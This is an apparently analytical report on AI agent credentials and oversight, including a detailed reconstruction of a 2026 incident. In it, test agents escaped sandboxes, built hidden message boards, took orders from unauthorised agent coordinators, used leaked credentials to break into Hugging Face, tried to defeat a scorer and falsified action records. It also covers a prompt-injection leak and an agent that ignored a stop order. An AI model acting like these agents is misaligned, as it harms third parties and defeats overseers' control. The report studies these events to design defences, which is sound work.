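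*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 real-world reports about agents and users' files, and inadequate user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't explain what the command would do. Approving "python3 setup.py", for example, permits whatever code that file contains. The study covers only reported problems, so it doesn't show how often approval works.

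*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which covers software practitioners, also cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadlines instead of growing trust.

Yan ran a more controlled test in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group had to approve or refuse every action. A second group decided on only ten, because a language model had already approved eight harmless ones. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

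| | Asked about every action | Model screens actions | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of excessive actions approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Share of excessive actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average total time | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The group that had written its own rules blocked the smallest share of excessive actions. Those participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then usually clicked yes. The study doesn't establish why, but writing the rules may have made them feel that the system had already filtered out anything dangerous.

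The study is good evidence that people approve many unrequested actions even when they aren't worn out, but it didn't measure fatigue directly. The people who saw the most prompts approved the smallest share of excessive actions, the opposite of what simple fatigue would produce. They saw only 18 prompts in a couple of minutes, though, so the result is weak evidence about someone who has answered prompts all week.

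Some of the approvals may also have been sensible. Most people in every group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which was outside the task but might have been welcome. Yan also added participants to the third group after the initial random assignment. That group did worse than the model-screened group, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

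### Approval by consequence and approval of plans

One way to reduce prompts is to ask only when an action has serious consequences. In Blackburn and colleagues' design, an agent acts alone within set limits, and a person must approve a new recipient, a larger amount or an irreversible payment. Yan's results are a reason for caution about this approach, since the participants also based their rules on consequences. But those participants wrote their own rules, and the study didn't test limits set by a company's security team, which might choose "never" more often.

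The system also has to recognise the consequences of an action. Yan built a classifier that labels tools from their names, descriptions and input formats. When a simulated user banned one type of action, the classifier missed 14% of the tools that could perform it and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user lowered the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. Yan concludes that the classifier isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. A company can avoid much of this problem by labelling its most dangerous tools by hand.

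Another option is to approve a plan before the agent starts. NIST calls this a "flight plan". The employee might approve a plan to get quotes from three named sellers and order ten laptops from the cheapest, for at most 15,000 dollars. The enforcement point would then allow those steps and ask for approval again only for steps outside the plan. Zhou and Zhang similarly suggest reusing an approval while its conditions still hold, and grouping several tool calls that carry out one decision.

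Progent provides some support for this approach, because only 6% of its rule updates were expansions that needed approval. However, its perfect result with human review came from an experiment, where the reviewers were probably more careful than a busy employee. People may also approve a long plan without reading it. Plans work best when they are short and the job is predictable.

A refusal must also limit what the agent does next. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes a user who refused several requests and then watched the agent try another approach. If the employee refuses an order from a particular seller, the decision point should block every route to that seller, including those through other tools or agents.

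### The order of an emergency stop

When monitoring reveals a serious problem, the company has to stop the agents before it investigates fully, because an agent that is still running can undo later steps.

1. **Halt the agents.** Operators should stop the agents' processes from outside, along with any program that would restart them. Telling an agent to stop is not enough. Yan recounts how an agent began deleting messages from a safety researcher's inbox, although she had told it to confirm before acting, and carried on when she told it to stop. The company can also set the decision point to refuse every request from these agents, which blocks any copy that operators haven't found yet. It should save memory and logs before anyone deletes them.

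2. **Revoke credentials and whatever they created.** The company should start with credentials that can obtain others, such as client secrets and refresh tokens. Next come access tokens, authority passed to other agents, and any accounts, keys or permissions that the agents created. If a thief outside the company also has a credential, the company should cancel it at the same time as it halts the agents.

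3. **Close the channels.** This includes channels that need no credential. According to OpenAI's timeline of the 2026 intrusion, the company had revoked agents' credentials and rebuilt its package store by 8 July, but an agent used unauthenticated requests to create a new message board there that day. The company should block writes to shared stores and cut off the agents' network access.

4. **Warn outside parties.** Sellers may need to cancel orders, and other services may need to cancel credentials. They may also have evidence that the company lacks. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked for the revocation of credentials and learned that it had already happened.

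5. **Rebuild.** Thakker points out that a hijacked agent can leave an instruction in its memory, a shared settings file or a reply template, and the next session may follow it. The company has to clean or replace everything the agents could write to. It can then restart them with new credentials and read-only access, and restore their other permissions gradually.

Stopping the purchasing agent doesn't cancel an order it submitted a second earlier, so someone has to contact the seller.

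Stopping every agent is also disruptive, so the company should be able to halt one copy, one type of agent or all of them. Thakker recommends that staff rehearse their response to a quiet attack, with clues revealed one at a time. At each stage, they must work out which agent is responsible, whether they can stop it without shutting down customer support, and who has the authority to decide. He also describes agents on one engineer's account that spent about 500,000 dollars on cloud services in 36 hours and were eventually discovered through the bill. A spending cap could have ended that session automatically, but it wouldn't stop an agent that leaks data while spending little.

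### Telling other services about a revocation

The Shared Signals Framework, another OpenID standard, lets one service send security events to others automatically, which avoids the delay of phoning every seller. Two related standards define these events. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) covers changes such as a revoked session or a changed credential, and Risk Incident Sharing and Coordination (RISC) covers events such as a disabled account.

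The seller arranges to receive events from the company's identity provider. When the company cuts off the purchasing agent, the provider creates a signed message that identifies the agent, the type of event and the time. The provider sends the message to the seller, or the seller collects it at the next check. The seller verifies the signature, finds the agent's account, ends its sessions and refuses its tokens. This shortens the last delay in the exposure window, the time that services take to stop accepting a revoked credential. If the seller accepts self-contained tokens, it also has to keep a record of which ones to refuse until they expire.

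The message reports an event but doesn't force the seller to act, so the company should agree on the response with the seller in advance. Both sides also need to use the same identifier for the agent, ideally a separate one for each copy. A seller the agent found recently probably won't be connected to the system, so tokens should still expire quickly.

An event about the purchasing agent doesn't automatically cover the supplier-checking agent. The company has to work out which other agents should lose authority, perhaps with a method like VERA, and send an event for each. A mistaken event could shut a working agent out of dozens of services at once, and the company might have to ask each service separately to let the agent back in.

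## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to attack it. The agents had first used one shared credential inside OpenAI to build an unsanctioned channel. They later found other people's credentials on the internet and passed them around on a second channel of the same kind. OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble in May and June but didn't shut down the first channel until 5 July. Three days later, the agents built the second one, which stayed open until 20 July.

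The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given software weakness. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the test would measure the models' full ability. According to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

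### One credential for many agents

The agents sometimes had to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal package store, Artifactory, which fetched packages from the internet and kept copies. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that many research jobs used the same credential for the store by design.

On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, so it saved a note in the store asking for a copy. The next day, other agents found notes like this one and began leaving their own. The shared credential already let them write to the store, so they didn't have to exploit a flaw.

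Agents were also using other people's credentials by then. On 13 May, an agent with some internet access used a Hugging Face token that its owner had exposed publicly. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated job found six exposed tokens and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity led to the July intrusion, but the activity showed about six weeks beforehand that agents would use leaked tokens.

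By 26 May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the store, partly by using information from the notes. An internal team noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access around that time. IANS Research's *Black Hat* (2026) reports that an OpenAI speaker later explained that a model that opens a way in can leave it open for other agents. Separate sandboxes offer much less protection when one agent's discovery is available to all the agents.

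### Alerts, a rebuild and a restart

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run exploited an unknown flaw in the store to turn the shared credential into an administrator's credential. They then created two administrator accounts, so withdrawing the shared credential would no longer have been enough to remove the agents.

The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that agents were probing the internal network. Responders linked the activity to ExploitGym and to the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. Over the following week, the agents became able to run commands in the store and shared more credentials on the board. By late on 4 July, their heavy use of the store had brought it down.

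The outage led to a much stronger response than the alert had. On 5 July, responders found an unauthorized account and other changes that only an administrator could make. They took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By early the next morning, OpenAI had a rebuilt store running. The company removed the shared credential from new jobs, blocked the flawed part of the store and restricted the requests that agents could make.

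These steps dealt with a compromised server but not a channel between agents. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or its significance. Many agents could still reach the same store and see what others had left in it. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

### A new board and 14 exposed credentials

Some of the agents in the new runs used a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was active. On 8 July, they built another board by creating directories whose names contained the messages.

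| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | An agent reaches the public internet through the rebuilt store |
| 8 July, 16:01 | An agent makes the first recorded write to a new message board |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face user credentials and shares them on the board |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server gives an agent internal information, including credentials |
| 11 July, 05:04 | An agent posts Hugging Face's production credentials on the board |
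| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its own command on a Hugging Face server |
| 13 July, 14:14 | An agent takes the last action that Hugging Face could recover |

METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research investigated the board together. They dated the first deliberate message on the main board to about 23:00 on 8 July, seven hours after the agent that wrote it had learned to create directories. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board.

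The 14 credentials belonged to Hugging Face users and were in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site. The agent that found them checked that the accounts could write to the platform, then posted the credentials for the other agents. METR mentions only two working credentials, while OpenAI's timeline describes all 14 as valid. The difference matters little, because one account with write access was enough to upload a file.

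These credentials let the agents do only what an ordinary user could. To go further, they uploaded data that exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems, and one of its servers disclosed credentials for the company's production environment. An agent posted the production credentials on the board 26 minutes later, which let agents that had played no part in the theft use them. For example, an agent running on GPT-5.6 took one from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of an evaluation dataset.

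The agents ran commands on 41 production servers, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code in one place to having administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The true number is probably higher, since Hugging Face could count only the actions it recovered.

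OpenAI did nothing deliberate to end the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time. METR thinks something external ended their runs but couldn't find out what. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents the next day.

### Why so many agents joined

Many of the agents had tasks that may be impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but these unsolved tasks made up 93% of those the agents discussed on the board.

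OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online, but METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer, which they expected to check how they had got their answers. METR found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task. They also developed ways to falsify the records of their actions.

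METR had a model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. It judged the main motive to be understanding the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for roughly 30%. METR didn't check these labels closely, but they support its account more than OpenAI's. The agents were trying to defeat a check that OpenAI hadn't included in the scorer, so they could have submitted their answers without attacking anyone.

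On the board, agents took orders from other agents that had no authority to give them. One coordinator, which called itself PHASEONE[big] in METR's partly redacted version, sent hundreds of assignments, and other agents passed parts of them on. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to this coordinator. The assignments formed a delegation chain that began without any person's authorization.

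Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that alerted one. One agent saw a private key in some logs and posted a call for urgent containment on the message board instead of alerting a person. A company shouldn't rely on its agents to report one another.

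SANS, a security training organisation, quotes a speaker who argued that the model hadn't gone rogue but had done what it was told, and that the incident was a failure of testing and containment. He seems right about containment, but METR reports that the agents were instructed to exploit only the specified weakness, so they were not doing what they were told when they attacked Hugging Face.

### How matching credentials connected the two investigations

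When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI didn't know that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its data. It didn't learn of its agents' role until about a week after the breach (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

The first clue came from a separate break-in on 19 July, when a monitoring tool detected unusual activity by accounts connected to the package store. Agents were breaking into OpenAI's own cloud systems, where they read 956 stored secrets. In another run that day, agents found a signing key that earlier agents had left in a part of the store readable without logging in, and used it to create a new administrator credential.

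While investigating, OpenAI found that agents had been storing files in an account on an outside service since 9 July. The agents had got into the account with another credential that someone had leaked online. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation.

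The match suggested that both companies were investigating the same intruder. It wasn't proof by itself, because two intruders can copy the same exposed credential. But Hugging Face's records also contained the network name of OpenAI's package store and the same outside account. OpenAI doesn't say whether the two matching credentials were among the 14 from the public dataset.

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 package-store repositories that agents had used for messages. They also removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, and shut down six groups of programs the agents had started. Later that day, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and cut the research sandboxes off from the package store. It stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. According to Axios, the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI in August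 as part of its own investigation.

### What the outside investigators could check

Three researchers from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They received a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, most of them very long.

The first two visits relied on about 285 records, which a later check by OpenAI suggested covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied a fuller set. The researchers traced 93 of 100 random messages from the board to the exact action that had written them, and six more to a likely author. The figure of about 1,200 agents therefore rests on nearly complete records. The figure of about 700 attackers is less certain because it depends on a model's judgement of what counted as taking part.

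OpenAI restricted METR's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records dated from 7 July or later. METR didn't examine the notes in May, the break-in on 19 July or the quality of OpenAI's response. The public account of those events comes almost entirely from OpenAI, as does the description of the decision on 27 June.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from redactions that METR describes. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also considered that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but it stands by its findings.

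The records were too long for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to analyze them. Its analysis contained errors that the researchers sometimes didn't notice for a while. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case it didn't make clear that an agent's deceptive change to Hugging Face's code was malicious. METR found no evidence that the model lied but couldn't rule that out. These problems affect claims about the agents' motives more than message counts, which ordinary software can produce.

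Forlini notes that OpenAI's report leaves out the agents' prompt. Outsiders therefore can't easily judge how much the agents' instructions contributed to the attack.

### OpenAI's view of communication between agents

OpenAI trains its most capable models to divide work among a small number of helpers through an official collaboration tool, and it doesn't consider communication between agents inherently a problem. In its account, the trouble began when agents with unrelated tasks communicated through a system that nobody had intended for messages.

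Training may have encouraged this. OpenAI believes that models learned from the official tool that collaboration helps, then tried to collaborate even when the tool was switched off. In some cases, an agent left a note in a shared system as a memory aid or a test, and another agent found it and concluded that other agents were present. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data that other agents weren't meant to have, rose sharply.

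OpenAI's view seems reasonable. The purchasing agent and the supplier-checking agent couldn't do their job without exchanging messages. But on an approved channel, a company can authenticate the agents, record their messages and close the channel. The board had none of these protections, and its lack of authentication eventually caused trouble for the agents themselves. On 13 July, one agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action that nobody wanted.

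Some agents then began signing their messages. At least 19 published public keys, and they sent 429 signed messages that day. A signature could show that two messages came from the same key holder, but no trusted authority had checked who that was. METR also found an agent that appeared to act on a signed message without verifying the signature.

### OpenAI's plan

OpenAI says high-risk jobs may no longer reach the internet, either directly or through another service, except that certain jobs may use a controlled cache of the web content they need. It is adding two separate layers of network controls, so that a flaw in one doesn't open the other. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that agents can reach, which should make it harder to build another message board.

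Automated monitors will read agents' reasoning and actions during training and testing. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, and to page someone at any hour for the most severe alerts. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is developing tools to stop evaluations by type of job, agent or task, and a way to end them automatically if nobody responds.

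Unauthorized coordination between agents will be one trigger for escalation, and OpenAI plans to specify who may decide to pause or restart work. It will also train models to resist harmful influence from messages on unverified channels.

The pausing rule is probably the most important change. On 27 June, responders had an alert and knew about the board, but the run continued because nobody thought it had to stop. Under the new rule, the run would stop unless responders could show the alert was false.

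OpenAI also claims that its current monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI made the assessment itself, when it already knew what to look for, and gives no details of how it tested the monitor.

### Analysis: which controls would have changed events

After the incident, OpenAI tested some of its product safeguards. In preliminary experiments, a second model that reviewed the agents' riskier actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. The software and standing instructions from OpenAI's coding product could also cut the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure to less than 1% of its earlier level. But neither OpenAI nor METR reports testing the four controls below, so these answers are inferences from the published timeline.

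| Step | Individual credentials | Read-only access | Monitoring the store | Faster escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents leave notes in May | Would identify the authors but not stop them | Would stop saved files if the store enforced it | Would reveal the notes | Could close the channel before July |
| Agents gain administrator access on 26 June | Little change | Little change | Unlikely to help in time | Only if staff had acted in May |
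| Agents build a new board on 8 July | Little change | Would block directories but not every kind of message | Would reveal the board within hours | Could prevent it if leaders knew about the first board |
| An agent posts 14 credentials on 10 July | Little change | Would make sharing harder | Would give warning | Could prevent it within about 42 hours of the new board |
| Agents enter Hugging Face's systems on 11 July | Little change | Little direct effect | Would give warning | Could prevent it within 19 hours of the post |
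| Agents read OpenAI's secrets on 19 July | Little change | Little change | An alert did come | Could prevent it within about two and a half hours of the alert |

**Individual credentials** would mainly have helped OpenAI respond. Staff could have seen which agents were writing notes in May, and on 27 June they could have cut off those agents without stopping the whole run. But the agents could have left the same notes using individual credentials with the same permissions. The new board in July also appeared after OpenAI had removed the shared credential, so the agents evidently didn't need that credential. OpenAI's plan doesn't mention giving each agent its own credential. This would be worth adding, because otherwise the next investigation will again have to work out from the agents' records which agent did what.

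**Read-only access** would have stopped the notes in May if it had worked. OpenAI's timeline calls the shared credential a "reader" credential, which suggests OpenAI may have thought it already had this protection. A company should test such a credential by trying to write with it. Even true read-only access might have left a gap, because the store kept a record of what agents requested. According to METR, the first board on 8 July used requests for made-up pages, whose names the store saved where other agents could see them. Closing that gap would require giving each agent its own copy of the store or hiding each agent's requests from the others. Read-only access also wouldn't have prevented the administrator break-in, which used a flaw that turned a reader into an administrator.

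**Traffic monitoring** based on a traffic matrix would have shown nothing unusual, because each agent connected only to the package store, which it was allowed to use. Inspecting the store's contents would have worked much better. METR examined the part that held the main board and found about 20 million entries. About 1.2 million began with "zz", the agents' usual prefix for messages, and fewer than 5% of the rest looked like ordinary use. A program could have detected this pattern without understanding the messages. However, detection alone would have changed little, because OpenAI had already detected the first board twice by the end of June.

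**Faster escalation** could have changed the most, especially early on. Action in May might have closed the first board before the research model learned from it. Stopping the run on 27 June would have been a day too late to prevent the administrator break-in, but it could have cut short the week of activity that followed. The July intrusion might still have happened if OpenAI had restarted the evaluations with the same kind of store. OpenAI responded quickly and fairly thoroughly on 5 July, but the agents had a new board three days later, so the leaders needed to know about the channel as well as the server.

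The last break-in, on 19 July, is the clearest case for the new rule. The alert came at 12:03, the agents were reading secrets by 14:43, and OpenAI began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. If staff had received the alert within 30 minutes and paused the run 30 minutes later, the agents would have stopped by about 13:03, more than an hour and a half before OpenAI's timeline records the theft.

None of these four controls would have made the 14 credentials safe. The credentials belonged to Hugging Face's users, and anyone could have found them. OpenAI's network controls would have stopped its own agents from using them, but not a thief using a tool like ARTEX. Expiry dates or sender-constrained tokens would have made the leaked credentials less useful to both the agents and a thief. Hugging Face could also have searched its public datasets for its users' credentials and revoked any it found.

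## Official guidance and the dispute over existing identity systems

On 1 May 2026, eleven days before an OpenAI agent left its first note in the package store, six national cyber agencies warned organisations about sharing keys among agents and about rogue agents that work through hidden channels. Governments have published a lot of advice on agents' credentials, but almost all of it, including this warning, is non-binding. Experts disagree about whether the identity systems the advice builds on are good enough.

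### Advice from six national agencies

The warning is in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom helped write. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies involved, announced the document.

The agencies recommend that organisations give every agent its own keys, keep a trusted registry of agents, and regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running. They also recommend refusing access to any agent or key that isn't in the registry, which keeps out unregistered agents that an ordinary inventory could miss. The agencies want organisations to stop agents from changing their own permissions, and to require an expiry time and a record of the chain whenever an agent delegates.

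The agencies overstate what some of their recommendations can do. They recommend mutual TLS for calls between agents "to ensure non-repudiation", but TLS doesn't let one side prove to an outsider what the other sent. They also suggest having several agents approve moderate-risk actions, with a person also approving high-risk ones. If those agents run on the same model and read the same malicious supplier record, they could all approve a bad order.

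Their most cautious advice is to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. A company that took this literally might let an agent compare laptops but not buy them.

### NIST's concept paper

Booth and colleagues propose that NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence build a demonstration of agent identity from commercially available products. The demonstration would show how to identify agents, authorize them, link them to users, log their actions and track where their data came from. The center would then publish a practice guide on how it built the example systems.

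Most of the standards under consideration appear throughout the laptop order: MCP, OAuth, SPIFFE and SCIM. The paper adds OpenID Connect, which builds on OAuth to identify who has signed in to an application, and Next Generation Access Control. Next Generation Access Control stores users, resources and rules in a single graph and can change permissions in response to events, such as a manager cutting the employee's budget. The list includes no protocol for messages between agents, such as A2A, although NIST invited suggestions.

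The first phase excludes external agents from untrusted sources. It would cover the purchasing agent and the supplier-checking agent, but not a credit agent the company found on the internet. Starting with agents that a company controls is sensible, but it leaves out the case that existing standards handle worst. Later phases could cover agents that serve individuals or the public.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

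### Five bad practices and ten tenets

NIST drew on those responses for its August post, which criticises five practices:

- giving agents a person's credentials, or sharing credentials among agents
- giving agents static or long-lived credentials
- granting agents overly broad access
- running agents under a person's account on a local computer
- relying too heavily on human approval, which can lead to approval fatigue

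NIST suggests narrowing an agent's access with *Rich Authorization Requests*, an OAuth extension that lets a program describe in detail the authority it wants. The purchasing agent's program could request permission to buy ten laptops for at most 15,000 dollars. NIST also suggests a sandbox to limit what agents on an employee's computer can reach.

NIST also warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may gain more by exploiting a software flaw or finding an abandoned credential. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had exploited a flaw to gain administrator access.

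A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises its ten tenets. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. An agent's permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try, and it should be unable to alter the record of its actions. The tenets cover consumers' agents as well as companies' own, so the scope of NIST's plans has grown since February.

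NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. It plans demonstrations and a practice guide, but Galluzzo's notice for a talk on 10 November still called the project "planned". Companies therefore have principles but no tested example of how to apply them.

The project is one of several at NIST. The *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, which NIST (2026) announced on 17 February, supports industry standards, open protocols for agents, and research on agent authentication and security.

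### Which documents are binding

| Document | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|
| NIST's concept paper | Nobody; it is a draft proposal |
| NIST's two posts, including the ten tenets | Nobody; they give advice |
| Guidelines from NIST's agent initiative | Nobody; NIST calls them voluntary |
| The six agencies' guidance | Nobody; it makes recommendations |
| The 2026 White House agreement with AI companies | Nobody; NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) describes it as nonbinding |
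| General laws on negligence, unfair business practices and public nuisance | Everyone they apply to, including companies that use agents |

Advice can still have legal effects. A customer can write NIST's tenets into a contract, and a court might treat a published warning as evidence of what a careful company should have known.

### Evidence on actual practice

Good evidence on how companies manage agents' credentials is hard to find. NIST calls credential sharing common, but it bases this on public comments and discussions with people in the field, which don't show how often it happens. People who respond to a paper about agent identity are also unlikely to be typical.

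Many of the available numbers come from vendors. *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, a 2026 position paper by Kalyanasundaram, cites reports by Entro Labs and Veza for the ratio of 144 non-human identities to each human one, and for the claim that the overwhelming majority of non-human identities have more access than they need. Both companies sell software for managing such access. Their numbers may be accurate, but they cover service accounts and keys as well as agents, so they don't show how companies treat agents specifically. CyberArk, the source of a much lower ratio, also sells identity software.

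### Extending existing standards

NIST, the OpenID Foundation and Kalyanasundaram want to adapt the standards that companies already use. Developers have spent years finding and fixing problems in these standards, and the OpenID Foundation's *New whitepaper tackles AI agent identity challenges* (2025) points to their use in billions of logins. A replacement would have to earn trust from scratch. If each vendor designed its own, their agents might not be able to work together.

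Kalyanasundaram, of the software company WSO2, argues that companies have mostly put agents into categories that don't fit them. An agent that uses an employee's login is invisible in the log. A service account may have no owner or expiry date. A workload identity shows which program is running but not who it is working for. An agent that runs as a browser plugin may not appear in the identity system.

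The proposed remedy combines existing parts. A short-lived workload credential identifies the purchasing agent, a token names both the agent and the employee, and a SCIM record names the person who is responsible for the agent. OAuth already distinguishes between an agent that acts for a user and one that acts under its own permissions, such as one that checks stock levels every night.

In a 2025 demonstration, security researchers placed a malicious message in a public GitHub issue, and an AI assistant connected through MCP read it and leaked data from the user's private repositories. Kalyanasundaram argues that a narrow, single-purpose token would have limited the damage even though the prompt injection worked. That seems right, because a token for the public repository alone wouldn't have given the assistant access to the private ones. Such a token still wouldn't have stopped the assistant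 from doing something harmful in the public repository.

The OpenID Foundation considers existing standards adequate for fairly simple agents that work inside one organisation under frequent human supervision. It expects problems when agents create other agents, cross company boundaries or make thousands of decisions a day. It therefore wants standards bodies to speed up work on delegation, and companies to start managing agents' identities, permissions and accountability now. It advises developers to leave security decisions to specialised authentication servers instead of building custom security into each system.

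Some readers of NIST's post think extending these standards is a mistake. One objected that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does there. This is true, but new kinds of credentials have the same limit, so it is a reason to add checks on agents' actions rather than to abandon OAuth.

Another reader, from the company Hushmesh, made the stronger objection that an agent's identity is only as trustworthy as the organisation behind it, including its administrators, servers and key storage. When agents from five companies work on one job, a seller has to trust all five, and today's protocols don't let it check most of what it is relying on. Hushmesh wants a new foundation that makes those dependencies verifiable. The company has a commercial interest in such a foundation, but the problem it describes is real.

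### Credentials that work across companies

SpruceID, a company that builds digital credentials, wrote *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) in response to NIST. It argues that OAuth, OpenID Connect, SPIFFE and SCIM don't fully handle authority that an agent carries from one organisation to another. It also objects to asking a person to approve a new OAuth connection each time an agent needs one.

Under SpruceID's proposal, the purchasing agent would have a long-lived identity and a digital wallet holding short-lived permissions as verifiable credentials. The seller could trace each permission back to a person or organisation with the legal authority to grant it. SpruceID would also write the permissions in a language that software can analyse mathematically, so the company could work out everything the agent is allowed to do before it acts.

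Portable credentials like these reduce the number of separate arrangements companies need. If each of 100 buyers had to set up trust with each of 100 sellers, they would need 10,000 arrangements. With a shared list of trusted issuers, each of the 200 companies would have to join only once. The buyer's identity provider also wouldn't have to be online for every order, and it wouldn't learn which sellers the agent visited.

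Kalyanasundaram agrees with much of this for agents working outside their own organisation, and SpruceID describes its credentials as a complement to existing standards. The two mainly differ over how soon portable credentials are needed. SpruceID would use them for an agent's permissions generally, while Kalyanasundaram would keep OAuth within a company and use portable credentials between companies.

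Portable credentials create problems of their own. Whoever decides which issuers belong on the shared list has considerable power, even if they never see a transaction. Revocation is also harder when the seller doesn't contact the issuer. The issuer can publish a list of revoked credentials, but a seller that downloads the list once an hour might accept a credential for almost an hour after it was revoked. Whoever holds the keys to the agent's wallet also has to protect them.

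People already use similar technology. EU countries must offer their citizens digital identity wallets, and some services accept mobile driving licences. This shows that organisations can verify portable credentials on a large scale, but an agent's credential may also have to limit what the agent buys or expire when a task ends, which a driving licence doesn't have to do. SpruceID suggests that NIST run tests comparing the security, cost and scalability of OAuth and portable credentials, which would be more useful than further argument between vendors.

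### A separate proof for each action

A third group argues that even a perfectly identified agent with a valid token may lack authority for a given action. David Forbes of BLOCK VECTOR Technologies made this case in a reply to NIST, "Identity Is Not Authority", arguing that a system should refuse a consequential action unless it can establish authority for that action.

The Provable Authority protocol applies this idea to payments. Blackburn and colleagues point out that the problem is older than AI agents. A finance director's authority may have changed since someone recorded it, or a supplier's bank account may change after a manager approves the invoice. Agents make such changes more dangerous because nobody may be watching when the payment goes through.

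In the laptop order, the purchasing agent would first get a credential that lets it propose a payment but not make one. The company's system would check the proposal against the agent's delegation and the company's rules, reserve 14,900 dollars from the budget, and issue a second credential for that exact payment. The payment service would accept the second credential once. It would release the money only if

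$$\text{MayCommit} = c_1 \land c_2 \land \cdots \land c_{10}$$

is true, where $\land$ means "and". The ten conditions are as follows.

| Condition | Example of what it would stop |
|---|---|
| $c_1$: The system has authenticated the agent | Another program using the agent's name |
| $c_2$: The agent's delegation is still valid | An order after the employee withdraws the grant |
| $c_3$: The supporting evidence is acceptable | An order based on an outdated check of the seller |
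| $c_4$: Compliance rules permit the action | A payment to a seller under sanctions |
| $c_5$: The company's workflow returns "allow" | An order that is still under review |
| $c_6$: Information about revocations is recent enough | Reliance on a check from before a revocation |
| $c_7$: The system has reserved the money | Two copies of the agent spending the same budget |
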